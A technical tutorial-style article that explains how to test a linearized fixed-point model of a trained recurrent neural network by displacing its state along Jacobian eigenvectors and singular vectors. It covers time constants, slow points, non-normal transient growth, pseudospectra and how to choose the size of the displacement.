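# Testing the linearized account of a trained recurrent network by displacing its state along Jacobian eigenvectors

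## What the displacement test asks and the concepts it needs

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a list of numbers, its state, from each step to the next. Training adjusts the network's connection weights until it performs a task, but does not show how the network performs it. Researchers in neuroscience and machine learning often use linearization to explain this. They look for states that barely change from one step to the next, and near each one they replace the network's equations with a linear model that can be solved exactly.

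The displacement test checks one prediction of a linear model near a fixed point that is meant to explain a trained network. The prediction is how fast the network recovers from a small push. An experimenter shifts the network's state slightly, once, and then lets the network run. The model gives a rate at which the shift should fade, with a different rate for each of several directions, and the test compares those rates with the network's actual behavior.

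### State, input and fixed points

A recurrent network computes x(t+1) = G(x(t), u(t)), where x(t) and u(t) are the state and input at step t, and G is the update rule. In the simplest networks, x holds one activity value per unit. In a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a widely used design with built-in memory cells, x has to include the hidden values and the cell values, because the next step depends on both. A linear map called the readout turns the state into the network's output. Some networks, mostly in neuroscience, run in continuous time and follow dx/dt = F(x, u), where F gives the velocity of the state.

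A fixed point is a state x* that the update leaves unchanged while the input stays constant, so that G(x*, u) = x* or F(x*, u) = 0. At a slow point, the state moves only slightly. A fixed point can attract nearby states, repel them, or, if it is a saddle point, attract along some directions and repel along others. An attracting fixed point is a natural way to store a memory, since a network that has settled into one stays there after the cue ends.

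The condition on the input is easy to overlook, but each constant input defines a different dynamical system with its own fixed points. *On the Dynamics of Learning Time-Aware Behavior with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) therefore treats each input symbol separately and computes the stability of its fixed points. The linearization method dates to *Opening the Black Box* (2013), in which Sussillo and Barak met the same issue. Their network produced sine waves at a frequency set by its input, and without that input the fixed points did not exist.

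The input should be held at the value the network receives during the part of the task under study. For a network that must remember something between brief pulses, that value is zero. For a network that reads text, the choice is less obvious. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, used a vector of zeros, then repeated the linearization with the average word vector and got similar results.

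Sometimes the experimenter has to hold more than the input fixed. The Continuous Thought Machine, an image classifier that runs for 50 internal steps on one picture, has a running memory that changes at every step. This changes its update rule, so the network has no fixed point in the ordinary sense. In *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve*, Hannagan (2026) froze the image features, the memory and the recent activity history at a given step, then iterated the remaining map. It converged to a fixed point in 3,055 of 3,072 cases. A linear model built at one of these fixed points describes the frozen map, and it applies to the running network only over spans short enough for the memory to change little.

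### Finding the points

Running a network until it settles will find attracting fixed points but not saddles, because the state slides away from a saddle along its unstable directions. Sussillo and Barak instead minimize a speed function,

q(x) = ½|F(x)|²,

where |F(x)| is the length of the velocity vector. For a network that runs in steps, F(x) stands for the movement in one step, G(x, u) − x. The function is zero at fixed points and positive everywhere else, and it has a minimum at a saddle just as it has at an attractor, so an ordinary optimizer can find both.

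The optimizer needs many well-chosen starting points. A large network may have fixed points in regions that its state never enters, and these would not help explain how it performs its task. Sussillo and Barak therefore started from states they had recorded during the task. In one memory network of 1,000 units, 600 such starts led to 26 distinct fixed points. *FixedPointFinder* (Golub and Sussillo, 2018) is a software toolbox for finding and characterizing fixed points in trained networks.

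A numerical search seldom reaches exactly zero, so the researcher must also decide how small q has to be for a point to count as a fixed point. Maheswaranathan and colleagues accepted points where q divided by the number of units was below 10⁻⁸. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (Yamaguti and Nakamura, 2026) required q itself to be below 10⁻¹⁰. Points that fail a strict threshold but pass a looser one are the slow points.

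### The Jacobian and its eigenvectors

Write δ for the difference between the current state and the fixed point. For small δ, a first-order Taylor expansion of the update rule gives

δ(t+1) ≈ J δ(t).

The matrix J is the Jacobian. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in the i-th number of the next state per unit of change in the j-th number of the current state. The linearized model is this equation, which omits every term where δ is squared or raised to a higher power. At a slow point, the model also includes a small constant vector equal to the movement the state would make from there without a displacement.

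The Jacobian depends on the network's current state, even though the weights are fixed. In the standard continuous-time network that Sussillo and Barak studied, the influence of unit j on unit i is the connection weight multiplied by the slope of unit j's activation function at its current value. A unit near its maximum has a slope near zero, so it passes on almost none of a disturbance. Two fixed points of the same network can therefore have quite different linear models.

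Multiplying a vector by J usually changes both its direction and its length. A right eigenvector, here called simply an eigenvector, is a direction r that J does not turn, so J r = λr, where λ is the eigenvalue. *Linear Analysis of RNN Dynamics* (Pollock, 2020), a tutorial for beginners, introduces eigenvectors as the straight-line paths of a linear system. A state pushed away from the fixed point along r stays on that line, and its distance from the fixed point changes by the factor λ at every step. If the state has N numbers, J generally has N such directions. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs, and each pair describes a rotation in a plane combined with growth or decay.

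A mode consists of an eigenvalue and its right and left eigenvectors. The left eigenvector measures how much of the mode any given displacement contains. When the right eigenvectors are not mutually perpendicular, a condition called non-normality, some displacements grow before they decay.

### From eigenvalue to time constant

In a network that runs in steps, a mode shrinks if |λ| is below 1, grows if it is above 1 and stays as it is at exactly 1. To turn the eigenvalue into a duration, Maheswaranathan and colleagues equate two ways of writing the same decay. After t steps the mode has the size |λ|ᵗ relative to its start, and an exponential decay with time constant τ has the size e^(−t/τ). Setting them equal gives

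τ = −1/ln|λ| steps.

This is the time in which the mode falls to 1/e, about 37%, of its starting size.

| Eigenvalue magnitude | Time constant (steps) | Left after 10 steps | Left after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | about 1,000 | 99% | 90% |
| 0.99 | 99.5 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 35% | under 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.1% | practically nothing |

In continuous time, the Jacobian contains the derivatives of the velocity, and a mode changes as e^(λt). Its time constant is −1/Re(λ), where Re(λ) is the real part of the eigenvalue, so an eigenvalue of −0.01 means a time constant of 100 time units. The border between decay and growth is at zero instead of one, so a mode with an eigenvalue of 0 never fades, whereas in discrete time it would vanish after a single step. The units also depend on the notation. *Spectrum of non-Hermitian deep-Hebbian neural networks* (2022) writes the solution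 as exp(Λt/τ), where τ is the time constant of every neuron, so an eigenvalue of −0.01 there means 100 neuronal time constants.

The time constant is very sensitive to the eigenvalue's magnitude near 1. A change from 0.999 to 0.998 cuts it from about 1,000 steps to about 500, and a change to 1.000 makes it infinite. An error of the same size at 0.5 has a negligible effect, so a linear model's predictions are least certain for the longest memories.

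### Why the eigenvalues need a test

A researcher computes the Jacobian's eigenvalues from derivatives at a single point, without moving the state. Whether the eigenvalues also describe the dynamics farther away has to be tested, and at a large enough distance they do not. *Different eigenvalue distributions encode the same temporal tasks in recurrent neural networks* (2020) gives an example. An eigenvalue in the unstable range implies unlimited exponential growth, but in the trained network the activation function flattens the growth, and the activity ends at a fixed level or in an oscillation. *From Redundancy to Minimality* (2026) argues more generally that fixed-point analysis alone is local and leaves out the transitions between local regimes.

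Even close to the fixed point, the linear model cannot determine whether a small push along a direction with eigenvalue 0 will die away or grow. For example, dx/dt = −x³ and dx/dt = x³ both have a fixed point at zero with an eigenvalue of exactly 0, but a small push dies away in the first system and grows in the second. The difference comes from the cubic term, which linearization drops. Such cases matter most for memory because a network that holds information for a long time operates near this borderline between decay and growth.

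Sussillo and Barak argue that linearization still works at slow points as long as the remaining movement is negligible on the time scale of the task. Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, argue that linear approximations are valid only around true fixed points, and they object that researchers choose the threshold for "slow" subjectively. The search for slow points can also distort the linear model. If the optimizer stops at a local minimum of q that is not a fixed point, the gradient of q is zero but the velocity is not, which can happen only if the velocity's Jacobian has an eigenvalue of zero. The linear model then contains a mode with an infinite time constant at a point where the state is moving. No general argument settles how much this matters in a given network, but researchers can test it by displacing the state and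 timing its response.

Many studies nonetheless infer memory or stability directly from eigenvalues. Maheswaranathan and colleagues inferred that the slowest mode of an LSTM trained on restaurant and business reviews lasts for about 1,000 words and the next two for about 100. Their linear model had an error of around 10% relative to the network over one step, but the two diverged over many steps, and a memory of 1,000 words spans many steps. *Emergent behavior and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking turbulent plumes* (2021) computes time constants from the Jacobian at every step of an agent's path, whether or not the state is near a fixed point. Yamaguti and Nakamura report a slowest relaxation time of 211 milliseconds, the median over 20 rhythm-generating networks, against a median of 72 milliseconds for the slowest single neuron. Their fixed points are unstable, however, so displacing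 the state along the slow direction would show the 211-millisecond decay only until the growing modes obscured it.

Abulikemu, Radmard and colleagues (2026) relied heavily on such inferences in *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network*. They studied the ordering of the human cortex from sensory to association regions, which brain scans show to be compressed in people with schizophrenia. To explore how this compression might affect computation, they trained 460 networks, five for each of 92 people, and pulled each network's connections toward a pattern derived from that person's scan. The networks had to keep two stimuli in memory across delays and report the stronger one.

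For each delay, Abulikemu and colleagues took about 1,000 states, minimized q starting from each with the input held constant, and kept the 100 slowest points. They then computed the largest eigenvalue magnitude at each point. Networks built from a wider sensory-to-association range tended to have smaller values (rank correlations of −0.42 and −0.38 for the two delays), and the researchers concluded that these networks hold their memories more stably. They link the result to the idea that brain states in schizophrenia are easier to disturb.

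But they did not describe disturbing any network. The correlation ranks networks by a derivative at selected points and does not measure how long a disturbed memory survives. The points were also worse in networks with a narrower range. These networks had higher values of q, so their eigenvalues came from places where the state was moving faster. At the average cutoff for the first delay, a q of 1.54 × 10⁻⁶, the state moves by about 0.0018 per step. If it kept that pace, it would move as far as a push of size 0.01 within six steps. The conclusion may well be right, and pushing the states of wide-range and narrow-range networks by equal amounts would test it directly.

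Direct comparisons are scarce. Hannagan found that one step of the Continuous Thought Machine reduced the distance between the state and the frozen fixed point to a median of 0.11 times its previous value. The largest eigenvalue magnitude at the same points had a median of 0.14. The two values agree closely, but the distances arose during normal running, not from pushes along a chosen eigenvector. An eigenvalue of 0.14 also corresponds to a time constant of half a step, so the result does not test slow modes.

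### Three predictions

Suppose the experimenter displaces the state from the fixed point by a distance ε along a right eigenvector r with a real eigenvalue λ. The linearized model predicts that after k steps the state will be on the same line, at a distance ε|λ|ᵏ from the fixed point. This gives three predictions, each of which can fail separately.

The linearized model predicts that a push along a fast-decaying direction shrinks at the rate given by its eigenvalue λ. If λ = 0.5, half of the push should be gone after one step and 99.9% after ten. A push that lasts for 50 steps contradicts the model, as does one that sends the state to a different fixed point.

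*Slow directions persist or drift.* If the eigenvalue λ is 0.999, about nine tenths of a push along its eigenvector should remain after 100 steps. In the ideal case, a line attractor, the slow direction runs along a line of fixed points that attracts nearby states, so a push along the line should last indefinitely. Trained networks usually only approximate this, with slow points in place of some or all of the fixed points, so the state may drift along the line. The experimenter then also has to measure the speed and direction of that drift.

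*The output changes by a computable amount.* If w is the vector of readout weights for one output, the push should change that output by ε(w·r) immediately and by ελᵏ(w·r) after k steps. The size of the effect depends on how closely r aligns with w, so a push at right angles to w should leave the output unchanged, even if the state takes 1,000 steps to recover.

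## What the linearized model predicts after a displacement

The linearized model multiplies the displacement from the fixed point by the Jacobian at every step. Let δ₀ be the displacement at the moment of the push and δₖ the displacement k steps later. The first step turns δ₀ into Jδ₀, the second turns that into J²δ₀, and after k steps

δₖ = Jᵏ δ₀.

This is the model's complete prediction for a displacement near a fixed point, but it is hard to check against a network in this form because each multiplication by J mixes all the numbers in the state, so a single number seldom follows a simple curve. Splitting the displacement into modes removes the mixing, because each step only multiplies a mode by its eigenvalue.

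### Splitting the displacement into modes

Put the right eigenvectors side by side as the columns of a matrix R, and the eigenvalues on the diagonal of a matrix Λ that has zeros everywhere else. The equations J rₐ = λₐ rₐ, one for each mode a, then become the single equation JR = RΛ. If R has an inverse L, it follows that J = RΛL. Squaring this gives RΛLRΛL, and since LR is the identity matrix, the middle pair cancels and leaves RΛ²L. The same cancellation happens at every further step, so Jᵏ = RΛᵏL. Written as a sum over the modes, the prediction is

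δₖ = Σₐ λₐᵏ rₐ (ℓₐ · δ₀).

Here ℓₐ is row a of L, the left eigenvector of mode a. The product ℓₐ · δ₀ is the amount of mode a in the push. Multiplying it by λₐᵏ gives the amount after k steps, and rₐ is the direction in which mode a displaces the state.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues used this formula to explain how their sentiment networks process words. In the linearized model, each word displaces the state by an amount that depends on its input vector. They took the dot product of each displacement with the left eigenvector of the slowest mode. Positive and negative words gave values of opposite sign, and neutral words gave values near zero. The right eigenvector of the same mode pointed along the line of fixed points. The left eigenvector thus determines which words change the network's running total, which is stored as the state's position along the right eigenvector.

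### Pushing along the right eigenvector, measuring with the left

Because LR is the identity matrix, ℓₐ · rₐ = 1, and ℓᵢ · rₐ = 0 for every other mode i. Software often scales each left and right eigenvector to length 1, which usually makes ℓₐ · rₐ differ from 1. The tester can fix this by dividing ℓₐ by ℓₐ · rₐ, or by computing L as the inverse of R.

Now let the push be δ₀ = ε rₐ, with ε as its size. All the products in the sum vanish except ℓₐ · δ₀, which equals ε, so

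δₖ = ε λₐᵏ rₐ.

The state thus stays on the line through the fixed point along rₐ. If λₐ is negative, the state jumps to the opposite side of the fixed point at every step. A push in any direction that is not an eigenvector excites several modes, and the size of the displacement then follows a mixture of their decay curves.

The left eigenvector is the right tool for the measurement because it isolates one mode from whatever else is in the displacement. Multiplying both sides of the general formula by ℓₐ gives

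ℓₐ · δₖ = λₐᵏ (ℓₐ · δ₀),

which holds for any push. On a logarithmic scale, the magnitude of this reading falls along a straight line with slope ln|λₐ|. If the tester instead projected the displacement onto rₐ, the reading would include part of every other mode whose eigenvector is not perpendicular to rₐ. This matters in a real network, where the terms that linearization drops soon feed a pure push into other modes.

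ℓₐ filters out the other modes, so its reading can follow λₐᵏ perfectly even if the state has left the line. The tester should therefore also record the total size of δₖ. In the linearized model, this size and the reading shrink together after a push along rₐ.

When two modes have the same eigenvalue, every direction in the plane spanned by their eigenvectors is also an eigenvector, and software returns an arbitrary pair. Trained networks often have several slow modes. Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020), in *The Geometry of Integration in Text Classification RNNs*, trained networks to sort texts into categories and found two slow modes for three categories and three for four. Almost all other modes faded within a few words. If two slow eigenvalues are nearly equal, it makes more sense to push the state in several directions within the slow plane than only along the two eigenvectors the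 software returns.

### Complex pairs

A complex eigenvalue has the form λ = |λ|e^(iθ), and its eigenvector has the form r = p + iq, where p and q are vectors of real numbers. An experimenter cannot add a complex vector to the state, but can push it anywhere in the plane that p and q span. A push of ε p gives

δₖ = ε |λ|ᵏ (cos(kθ) p − sin(kθ) q).

The displacement rotates within the plane as it shrinks. Its time constant is −1/ln|λ| steps, as for a real eigenvalue, and one full turn takes 2π/θ steps. For example, with |λ| = 0.95 and θ = 0.2, the time constant is 19.5 steps and the rotation period is 31.4 steps, so about 20% of the displacement remains after one turn. In continuous time, an eigenvalue α ± iω gives a period of 2π/ω.

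The vectors p and q are usually neither perpendicular nor equally long, so the state follows a stretched spiral. Its distance from the fixed point can rise and fall within a turn even though the mode decays steadily. The left eigenvector ℓ, which is also complex, gives a measure without this oscillation. The magnitude of ℓ · δₖ (computed without complex conjugation) is multiplied by exactly |λ| at each step, and its angle advances by θ.

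Tracking the angle also helps when a mode fades before it completes a turn, because a tester who waited for a visible oscillation would miss the rotation. *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics* fitted linear models to recordings from monkeys making decisions. Early in a trial, choice-related activity ran mainly along modes with time constants of 140 to 224 milliseconds and rotation frequencies above 1 hertz. At 1 hertz, even the slowest-decaying of these modes would lose about 99% of its size in one full turn.

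A network that Sussillo and Barak trained to generate sine waves had a fixed point for each of 51 target frequencies, each with one unstable pair of complex eigenvalues. The imaginary part ω, which is the rotation frequency the linearized model predicts, closely matched the target frequency in all 51 cases, even though the oscillation ran far from the fixed point. Sussillo and Barak attributed the match to the linear term of the Taylor expansion, which was at least twice as large as the quadratic term along every trajectory. The comparison supports the predicted rotation period but not the predicted growth rate, because the oscillation's amplitude stayed constant.

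### The constant term at slow points

At a slow point xₛ, the update moves the state even without a push. Let c = G(xₛ, u) − xₛ be this movement in one step. The linearized model is then

δₖ₊₁ = J δₖ + c.

In continuous time, F(xₛ) takes the place of c. Let mₖ = ℓₐ · δₖ be the reading for mode a, and cₐ = ℓₐ · c the amount of that mode in the constant term. Applying the equation k times gives

mₖ = λₐᵏ m₀ + cₐ (1 − λₐᵏ)/(1 − λₐ).

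If λₐ is exactly 1, the last term becomes k cₐ, a drift at constant speed.

The constant hardly affects fast modes. With λₐ = 0.5, its contribution levels off at 2cₐ within a few steps. It accumulates in slow modes. With λₐ = 0.999, a push of 0.01 and a constant of 0.0001 per step, about 0.0090 of the push is left after 100 steps, but the constant has added 0.0095. The tester would measure a displacement of almost 0.019 and might conclude that the push had grown, even though it had decayed at the rate set by its eigenvalue.

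The tester can remove the constant term by doing a second run from xₛ without a push and subtracting it from the pushed run. The term is the same in both runs, so it cancels. In the linearized model, the difference after k steps is exactly Jᵏδ₀.

Sussillo and Barak found the constant term negligible in practice but included it for correctness. They constructed a two-dimensional system in which it is essential. The system has no fixed point, but its speed has a minimum at one location. The Jacobian there has eigenvalue 0 along (1, 1) and −2 along (1, −1), and the constant term points along (1, 1). (The paper prints −√2, but its matrix has the eigenvalue −2.) The linearized model therefore predicts that a displacement along (1, −1) decays quickly, while one along (1, 1) persists as the state drifts along that same direction.

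The same happens wherever the speed function q has a local minimum above zero, because the velocity there is a left eigenvector of the Jacobian with eigenvalue 0. The constant term therefore always drives the mode that does not decay, which is usually the one the tester most wants to measure.

### Growth before decay

If the eigenvectors of J are mutually perpendicular, J is normal, and the eigenvalues limit every possible push. No displacement can shrink more slowly than |λ|ᵏ for the largest |λ|. With a non-normal Jacobian this guarantee is gone. A small example shows why:

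J = [[0.9, 1], [0, 0.8]].

The eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.8, so both modes decay, with time constants of 9.5 and 4.5 steps. The unit eigenvectors are r₁ = (1, 0) and r₂ = (0.995, −0.0995), which are less than 6 degrees apart. The matching left eigenvectors are ℓ₁ = (1, 10) and ℓ₂ = (0, −10.05).

A push of (0, 1) has size 1, but ℓ₁ gives a reading of 10 for it and ℓ₂ a reading of −10.05. In terms of modes, the push is the difference between two displacements that are each ten times its size and almost cancel. The second mode decays faster than the first, so the cancellation fails after a few steps and the first mode becomes visible. The exact result is

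Jᵏ(0, 1) = (10(0.9ᵏ − 0.8ᵏ), 0.8ᵏ).

| Step | Size after a push of (0, 1) | Size after a push along r₁ | Size after a push along r₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.28 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 2.23 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 2.71 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 2.42 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 1.10 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 30 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.001 |

The displacement peaks at about 2.7 times its original size at step 6 and returns to its original size around step 21. After that, it is multiplied by about 0.9 at each step, as the slower eigenvalue predicts. Displacements along r₁ and r₂ decay smoothly from the start. A tester who used only these two would confirm both eigenvalues but miss that the system can nearly triple a displacement.

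If the 1 in the corner of J were 0, the eigenvalues would be the same, but no displacement would grow. *Non-normal Recurrent Neural Network (nnRNN)* (2019) points out that a normal and a non-normal matrix with identical eigenvalues behave alike in the long term but can differ greatly in the short term.

The angle between the eigenvectors is a quick indicator of such growth. *Non-normal Dynamics on Non-reciprocal Networks* (2025) uses it as a measure of non-normality and associates smaller angles with stronger transient effects. But the angle alone doesn't determine whether a push grows. Changing J to [[0.9, 0.1], [0, 0.89]] keeps the same two eigenvectors, yet no push grows, because the two modes now decay at almost the same rate and keep cancelling until both are small.

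In the extreme case, the eigenvectors coincide. The matrix [[0.9, 1], [0, 0.9]] has only one eigenvector direction, so R has no inverse and the expansion into modes does not exist. The formula δₖ = Jᵏδ₀ still holds, and a push of (0, 1) grows to a length of about 3.9 at step 9.

### Directions that reveal the growth

To detect transient growth, the tester also needs to push the state in directions found by the singular value decomposition of Jᵏ, where k is the number of steps after the push. The largest singular value σ is the greatest possible growth factor over those k steps. The matching right singular vector v is the direction of the push that grows most, and the matching left singular vector w is the direction of the resulting displacement. The linearized model predicts that a push of εv becomes εσw after k steps.

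The direction in which a push grows most depends on the number of steps, k, so the calculation is worth repeating for several values of k. In the example, the push that grows most in one step is (0.54, 0.84), by a factor of 1.49. Over six steps it is (0.19, 0.98), by a factor of 2.76, so (0, 1) was already close to the worst case. If the largest singular value of J is at most 1, no push can grow in any number of steps, and the tester can skip the search for growth.

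Hannagan made this kind of push in the Continuous Thought Machine, with its memory frozen. The Jacobian's largest singular value at the fixed points had a median of 3.2 and reached 74, so some displacements should grow in one step, although the mostly small eigenvalues suggest that any displacement should almost vanish. He displaced the state along the most-stretched direction at 32 fixed points. The displacement grew by a median factor of 2.7 in one step, and the median ratio of measured to predicted growth was 1.000. This is strong evidence that the one-step prediction holds for small displacements, but it does not show how the displacement decays afterwards.

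Pushes in random directions would not have shown the effect. Their typical stretch in the same network was about 0.07, because the state has 4,096 numbers and a random push has only about 1/64 of its length along any particular direction. A stretch of 3.2 along one direction therefore contributes just 0.05.

Random pushes work better in small systems. The linear models of monkey prefrontal cortex in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics* had only 16 to 18 dimensions. In the version whose recurrent connections changed with the task, even random pulses grew on average before they decayed, and pulses along left eigenvectors grew more. Among pushes of size 1, one along ℓₐ contains the most of mode a, so it is a useful addition to the test. In the 2×2 example, a push along ℓ₁ grows by a factor of 2.74 in six steps, nearly the maximum.

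The Schur decomposition shows where the growth comes from. It describes J in perpendicular directions that make the matrix triangular, with the eigenvalues on the diagonal and a 2×2 block for each complex pair. *Nonnormal amplification in random balanced neuronal networks* (2012) interprets the off-diagonal entries as a hidden feedforward network, in which activity along one direction drives activity along the next without feeding back. The 2×2 example is already in this form. The 1 in its upper-right corner passes activity from the second coordinate to the first, so the push of (0, 1) starts at the beginning of this chain.

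Schur directions depend on the order of the eigenvalues on the diagonal, which is arbitrary. If 0.8 comes first in the example, the direction at the start of the chain is (0.0995, 0.995) instead of (0, 1). A tester who uses Schur directions has to report the order. Singular vectors do not have this problem unless two singular values are equal, so they are the better default.

The recording after each extra push must also be long enough. *Non-normal spectral signatures of instability in neural network training dynamics* (Ghosh, 2026) is about the optimizers that train networks, but it gives a bound that helps set this length. The size of a displacement after k steps is at most κ|λ|ᵏ times its initial size, where |λ| is the largest eigenvalue magnitude and κ is the condition number of R, the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value. In the example κ is 20, so the bound guarantees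 that every displacement is smaller than it started by step 29, and in fact this happens by step 22. A large κ does not prove that any displacement grows.

### The Henrici index

The Henrici index measures how far a matrix is from being normal. Let ‖J‖ be the square root of the sum of all squared entries of J. The index is

d = √(‖J‖² − Σ|λₐ|²) / ‖J‖.

The index measures how much of a matrix its eigenvalues do not account for. It is 0 for a normal matrix and 1 for a nonzero matrix whose eigenvalues are all zero. In the 2×2 example, the squared entries add up to 2.45 and the squared eigenvalues to 1.45, which gives an index of 0.64.

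A high index means that testing pushes along eigenvectors is not enough, but it doesn't show whether any push will grow. Hannagan reports an index of 0.99 for the image classifier described above, and his figures imply an index of about 0.92 for a smaller version trained on handwritten digits. Both networks are far from normal, but the smaller one's largest singular value never exceeded 0.77, so every push to its state shrinks from the first step.

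The index also depends on how the tester writes the dynamics. Subtracting the identity matrix from J gives the matrix for the change in the state per step, which is closer to the continuous-time form. This leaves the eigenvectors unchanged but raises the index of the 2×2 example from 0.64 to 0.98. Comparing a discrete-time network with a continuous-time one on this index would therefore be misleading.

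Many published values of this index describe matrices other than the Jacobian. *Task-Parametrized Dynamics* (Jarne, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) reports that every network trained in the study was non-normal by this measure, but the values were computed from the recurrent weights. *Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification* (Pereira-Obilinovic, Daie and colleagues, 2025) reports a mean of 0.78 for a matrix of interactions between activity patterns. Because the Jacobian also includes the slopes of the activation functions, it can be non-normal even when the weight matrix is symmetric and therefore normal. Only the index of the Jacobian at the tested point is relevant to the displacement test.

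### Pseudospectra

A pseudospectrum shows how far the eigenvalues could move if the matrix were slightly different. For a tolerance η, it is the set of all numbers that are eigenvalues of J + E for some matrix E whose largest singular value is at most η. If J is normal, this set consists of discs of radius η around the eigenvalues, but if J is non-normal, it can extend much farther from the eigenvalues.

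In the 2×2 example, changing the 0 in the lower left corner to 0.01 raises the larger eigenvalue from 0.90 to 0.96, and its time constant from 9.5 to about 26 steps. Changing it to 0.02 raises the eigenvalue to exactly 1, so the mode never decays. If J were normal with the same eigenvalues, the change would have to be at least 0.1 for an eigenvalue to reach 1.

This sensitivity matters even though the tester knows a trained network's weights exactly, because the Jacobian also depends on the state. It changes if the fixed point is slightly inaccurate or if the push moves the state to where the activation functions have different slopes. If the pseudospectrum is wide at the scale of these errors, a mismatch between the predicted and measured time constants is weak evidence against the linear account. The length of a mode's left eigenvector gives a quick estimate of that mode's sensitivity.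 With rₐ scaled to length 1, a small error in J can shift λₐ by up to roughly the size of the error times the length of ℓₐ (about 10 in the example).

In the 2×2 example, the eigenvectors are nearly parallel but still predict the response to every push exactly, as long as J is exact. *Matrix symmetry and normality in multimode fiber transport*, a study of light in optical fibers, argues that the eigenmodes of highly non-normal systems have no well-defined meaning and are of little use for describing them. That claim is too strong for the displacement test in general, but it applies when the errors in J are large enough to move the eigenvalues substantially.

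Pseudospectra also give limits on transient growth, through a result called the Kreiss matrix theorem. Let ρ(η) be the largest magnitude in the pseudospectrum for tolerance η. The Kreiss constant K is the largest value of (ρ(η) − 1)/η over all tolerances, so it is large if small changes to J can push an eigenvalue well past 1. Mitchell (2019), in *Computing the Kreiss Constant of a Matrix*, gives the theorem in the form

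K ≤ (largest growth factor over all k) ≤ e n K,

where e is about 2.718 and n is the number of rows in J. In the example K is about 1.87, so the theorem puts the largest growth factor between 1.87 and about 10. The actual value is 2.76.

A large K guarantees that some push will grow, so the lower limit is useful in a network of any size. The upper limit increases with n, which makes it too loose to be useful in a large network. For a state of 4,096 numbers, it is about 11,000 times the lower limit. Computing K is also slow, because even Mitchell's faster exact algorithms need a number of operations that grows on average as n⁴. For a large network, it is faster and more precise to compute the largest singular value of Jᵏ directly for each step k that the test will cover.

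## Choosing how far to displace the state

In the linearized model, doubling the size of the push, ε, doubles the displacement at every later step and leaves the time constants unchanged. In a trained network, ε needs to be large enough that its effect can be distinguished from residual drift, rounding errors and noise, but small enough that the terms dropped by linearization remain negligible. The range of usable sizes differs from one direction to the next.

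### Two inequalities

Near a point xₛ, the velocity of the state is

F(xₛ + δ) = F(xₛ) + Jδ + quadratic term + higher terms.

Sussillo and Barak consider linearization reasonable where the linear term Jδ is longer than both the constant F(xₛ) and the quadratic term. In a network that runs in steps, J − I replaces J.

For a push of size ε along a unit eigenvector with a real eigenvalue, the linear term has length |μ|ε, where μ is λ in continuous time and λ − 1 in discrete time. The quadratic term has length bε², where b measures the curvature of the dynamics in that direction. The two inequalities then give a smallest and a largest push:

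|F(xₛ)|/|μ| < ε < |μ|/b.

The lower limit on the displacement is zero at an exact fixed point but positive at a slow point, so the valid region around a slow point is roughly a ring.

Slow modes have the narrowest range, because a small |μ| raises the lower limit and reduces the upper one. No push satisfies both limits once |F(xₛ)| exceeds μ²/b. Since q is half the square of |F(xₛ)|, halving |μ| makes the largest q that leaves any range 16 times smaller. At a point with q = 10⁻¹⁰, the state moves by 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ per step, so the lower limit is about 0.00003 for a mode with λ = 0.5 and 0.014 for one with λ = 0.999.

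Sussillo and Barak replaced a network that averages its last two inputs with a patchwork of 2,000 linear models. A stricter threshold on q made each linear model better, but the models then covered less of the region where the network stores its memories. They settled on points with q just below 10⁻¹⁰.

Theory does not supply the right displacement size either. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) justifies linearization with the Hartman–Grobman theorem. The theorem guarantees that a nonlinear system behaves qualitatively like its linearized model in some neighborhood of a fixed point, provided that no mode lies exactly on the border between growth and decay, but it does not give the size of that neighborhood.

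### A slow point with numbers

Both limits are easy to calculate for the two-variable system that Sussillo and Barak used to show the effect of the constant term:

dx₁/dt = x₂ − (x₁² + 1/4 + a)

dx₂/dt = x₁ − x₂

If a is slightly above zero, the slow point is at (1/2, 1/2 + a/2). The velocity there is −(a/2)(1, 1), so with a = 0.01 the speed is 0.0071. The eigenvalues are still −2 along (1, −1) and 0 along (1, 1). All the curvature comes from x₁², so a push of size ε along either eigenvector adds a quadratic term of length ε²/2.

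Along the fast direction, the linear term is 2ε. It exceeds 0.0071 when ε is above 0.0035, and it exceeds ε²/2 when ε is below 4. Even below 4, the linearized model can predict the wrong direction of motion. After a push of 3 along (−1, 1), it predicts that x₁ will start moving back, but in the full system x₁ moves farther away. To keep each of the other two terms below a tenth of the linear term, ε has to be between 0.035 and 0.4.

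Along the slow direction, the linear term is zero for displacements of every size, so none satisfies the inequalities. The motion depends instead on the constant term, which contributes a speed of a/√2 along (1, 1), and the curvature, which contributes ε²/(2√2). The two speeds are equal at ε = √(2a), or about 0.14. Well below this distance the state drifts at an almost constant speed, and well above it the speed grows with the square of the distance.

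A push that is only roughly aligned with the slow direction, (1, 1), can satisfy the inequalities by accident. If it is 5 degrees off, every size between about 0.04 and 0.3 passes, because the small fast component supplies a linear term. But the slow component makes up nearly all of the push, and the linearization describes it no better than when the push is exactly aligned. The tester should therefore apply the inequalities to one mode at a time.

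### Limits on small pushes

Subtracting an unpushed run reduces the effect of leftover movement, but removes it completely only in the linearized model. In the full system, the Jacobian changes as both runs drift. With a = 0.01, the unpushed state drifts by about 0.08 in 10 time units, and the eigenvalue that started at 0 rises to about 0.06. Even a tiny push along the slow direction grows by about 30% in that time, although the linearized model predicts no change.

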